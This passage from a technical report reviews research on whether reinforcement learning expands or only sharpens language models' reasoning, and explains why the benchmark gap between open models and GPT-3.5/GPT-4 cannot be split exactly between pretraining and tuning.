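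Other researchers have found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen math model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Much of the improvement came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that training changes which answers a model gives more than how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

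The main objection is that a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (May 2025, cited in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, 2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training. Some problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had been able to solve became unsolvable. Restricting training updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level.

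*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes an explanation for the losses. If the model's most common answer to a problem is correct, training makes the model give that answer more reliably. If the correct answer appears but is not the most common one, training can make the model stop giving it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model may also solve new problems by becoming more reliable at familiar steps, without learning new kinds of steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. Its chance of completing the solution is 0.08%, so it would probably fail even with 256 attempts. At 95% per step, the chance rises to 36%.

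Reinforcement learning still needs an occasional success to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guides the model on a few problems at the edge of its ability so that some attempts succeed. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training, but the guidance adds knowledge from outside the model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, concludes that the result depends on how close the base model is to solving the task.

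This debate is about what a model can do with hundreds of attempts, but most of the scores that showed open models behind GPT-3.5 allow only one. A large part of a benchmark deficit could therefore come from tuning even if Yue and colleagues are right, because an ability that appears once in 200 attempts will rarely show up in a single attempt. Coding with Llama 2 is a partial exception. The 70-billion-parameter base model solved 60.1% of the HumanEval problems with ten attempts each, while Wang and colleagues measured 72.2% for ChatGPT with one. Even if tuning had made the model solve on its first attempt everything it could solve in ten, it would still have trailed ChatGPT.

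### Why no exact percentage is possible

The contribution of pretraining depends on the order in which one counts. Let $S(b,t)$ be the score of a model with base model $b$ and tuning method $t$. Going from an older base model and method ($b_1$, $t_1$) to newer ones ($b_2$, $t_2$) changes the score by

$$S(b_2,t_2)-S(b_1,t_1)=\big[S(b_2,t_1)-S(b_1,t_1)\big]+\big[S(b_2,t_2)-S(b_2,t_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the base model, and the second is the effect of tuning. Changing the tuning first and the base model second is equally valid, but can give different sizes for the two effects.

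In the reasoning scores from Ivison and colleagues, the share of the improvement attributed to the base model depends on whether it is changed before or after PPO is added. Llama 2 13B scored 47.8 after SFT, and Llama 3 8B scored 60.8 after SFT and PPO, a difference of 13.0 points. The base model accounts for 10.8 of those points (83%) if it is changed first, but only 6.9 (53%) if PPO is added first.

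All four scores exist in that case. Dividing the gap between Tülu 2 and GPT-3.5 the same way would require applying Tülu 2's tuning to GPT-3.5's base model and OpenAI's tuning to Llama 2. Outsiders have neither OpenAI's weights nor its tuning data. For GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

The gap between the base models isn't enough to work out how much of the deficit came from pretraining. On GSM8K, GPT-4's base model led Llama 2 70B by 36.5 points, but the tuned GPT-4 led Tülu 2+DPO by only 23.5. Dividing the first gap by the second would attribute 155% of the deficit to pretraining.

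The line between pretraining and tuning is unclear. GPT-4 was trained on GSM8K training problems during pretraining and Tülu 2 during SFT, so an accounting by stage would count the same kind of training under different stages.
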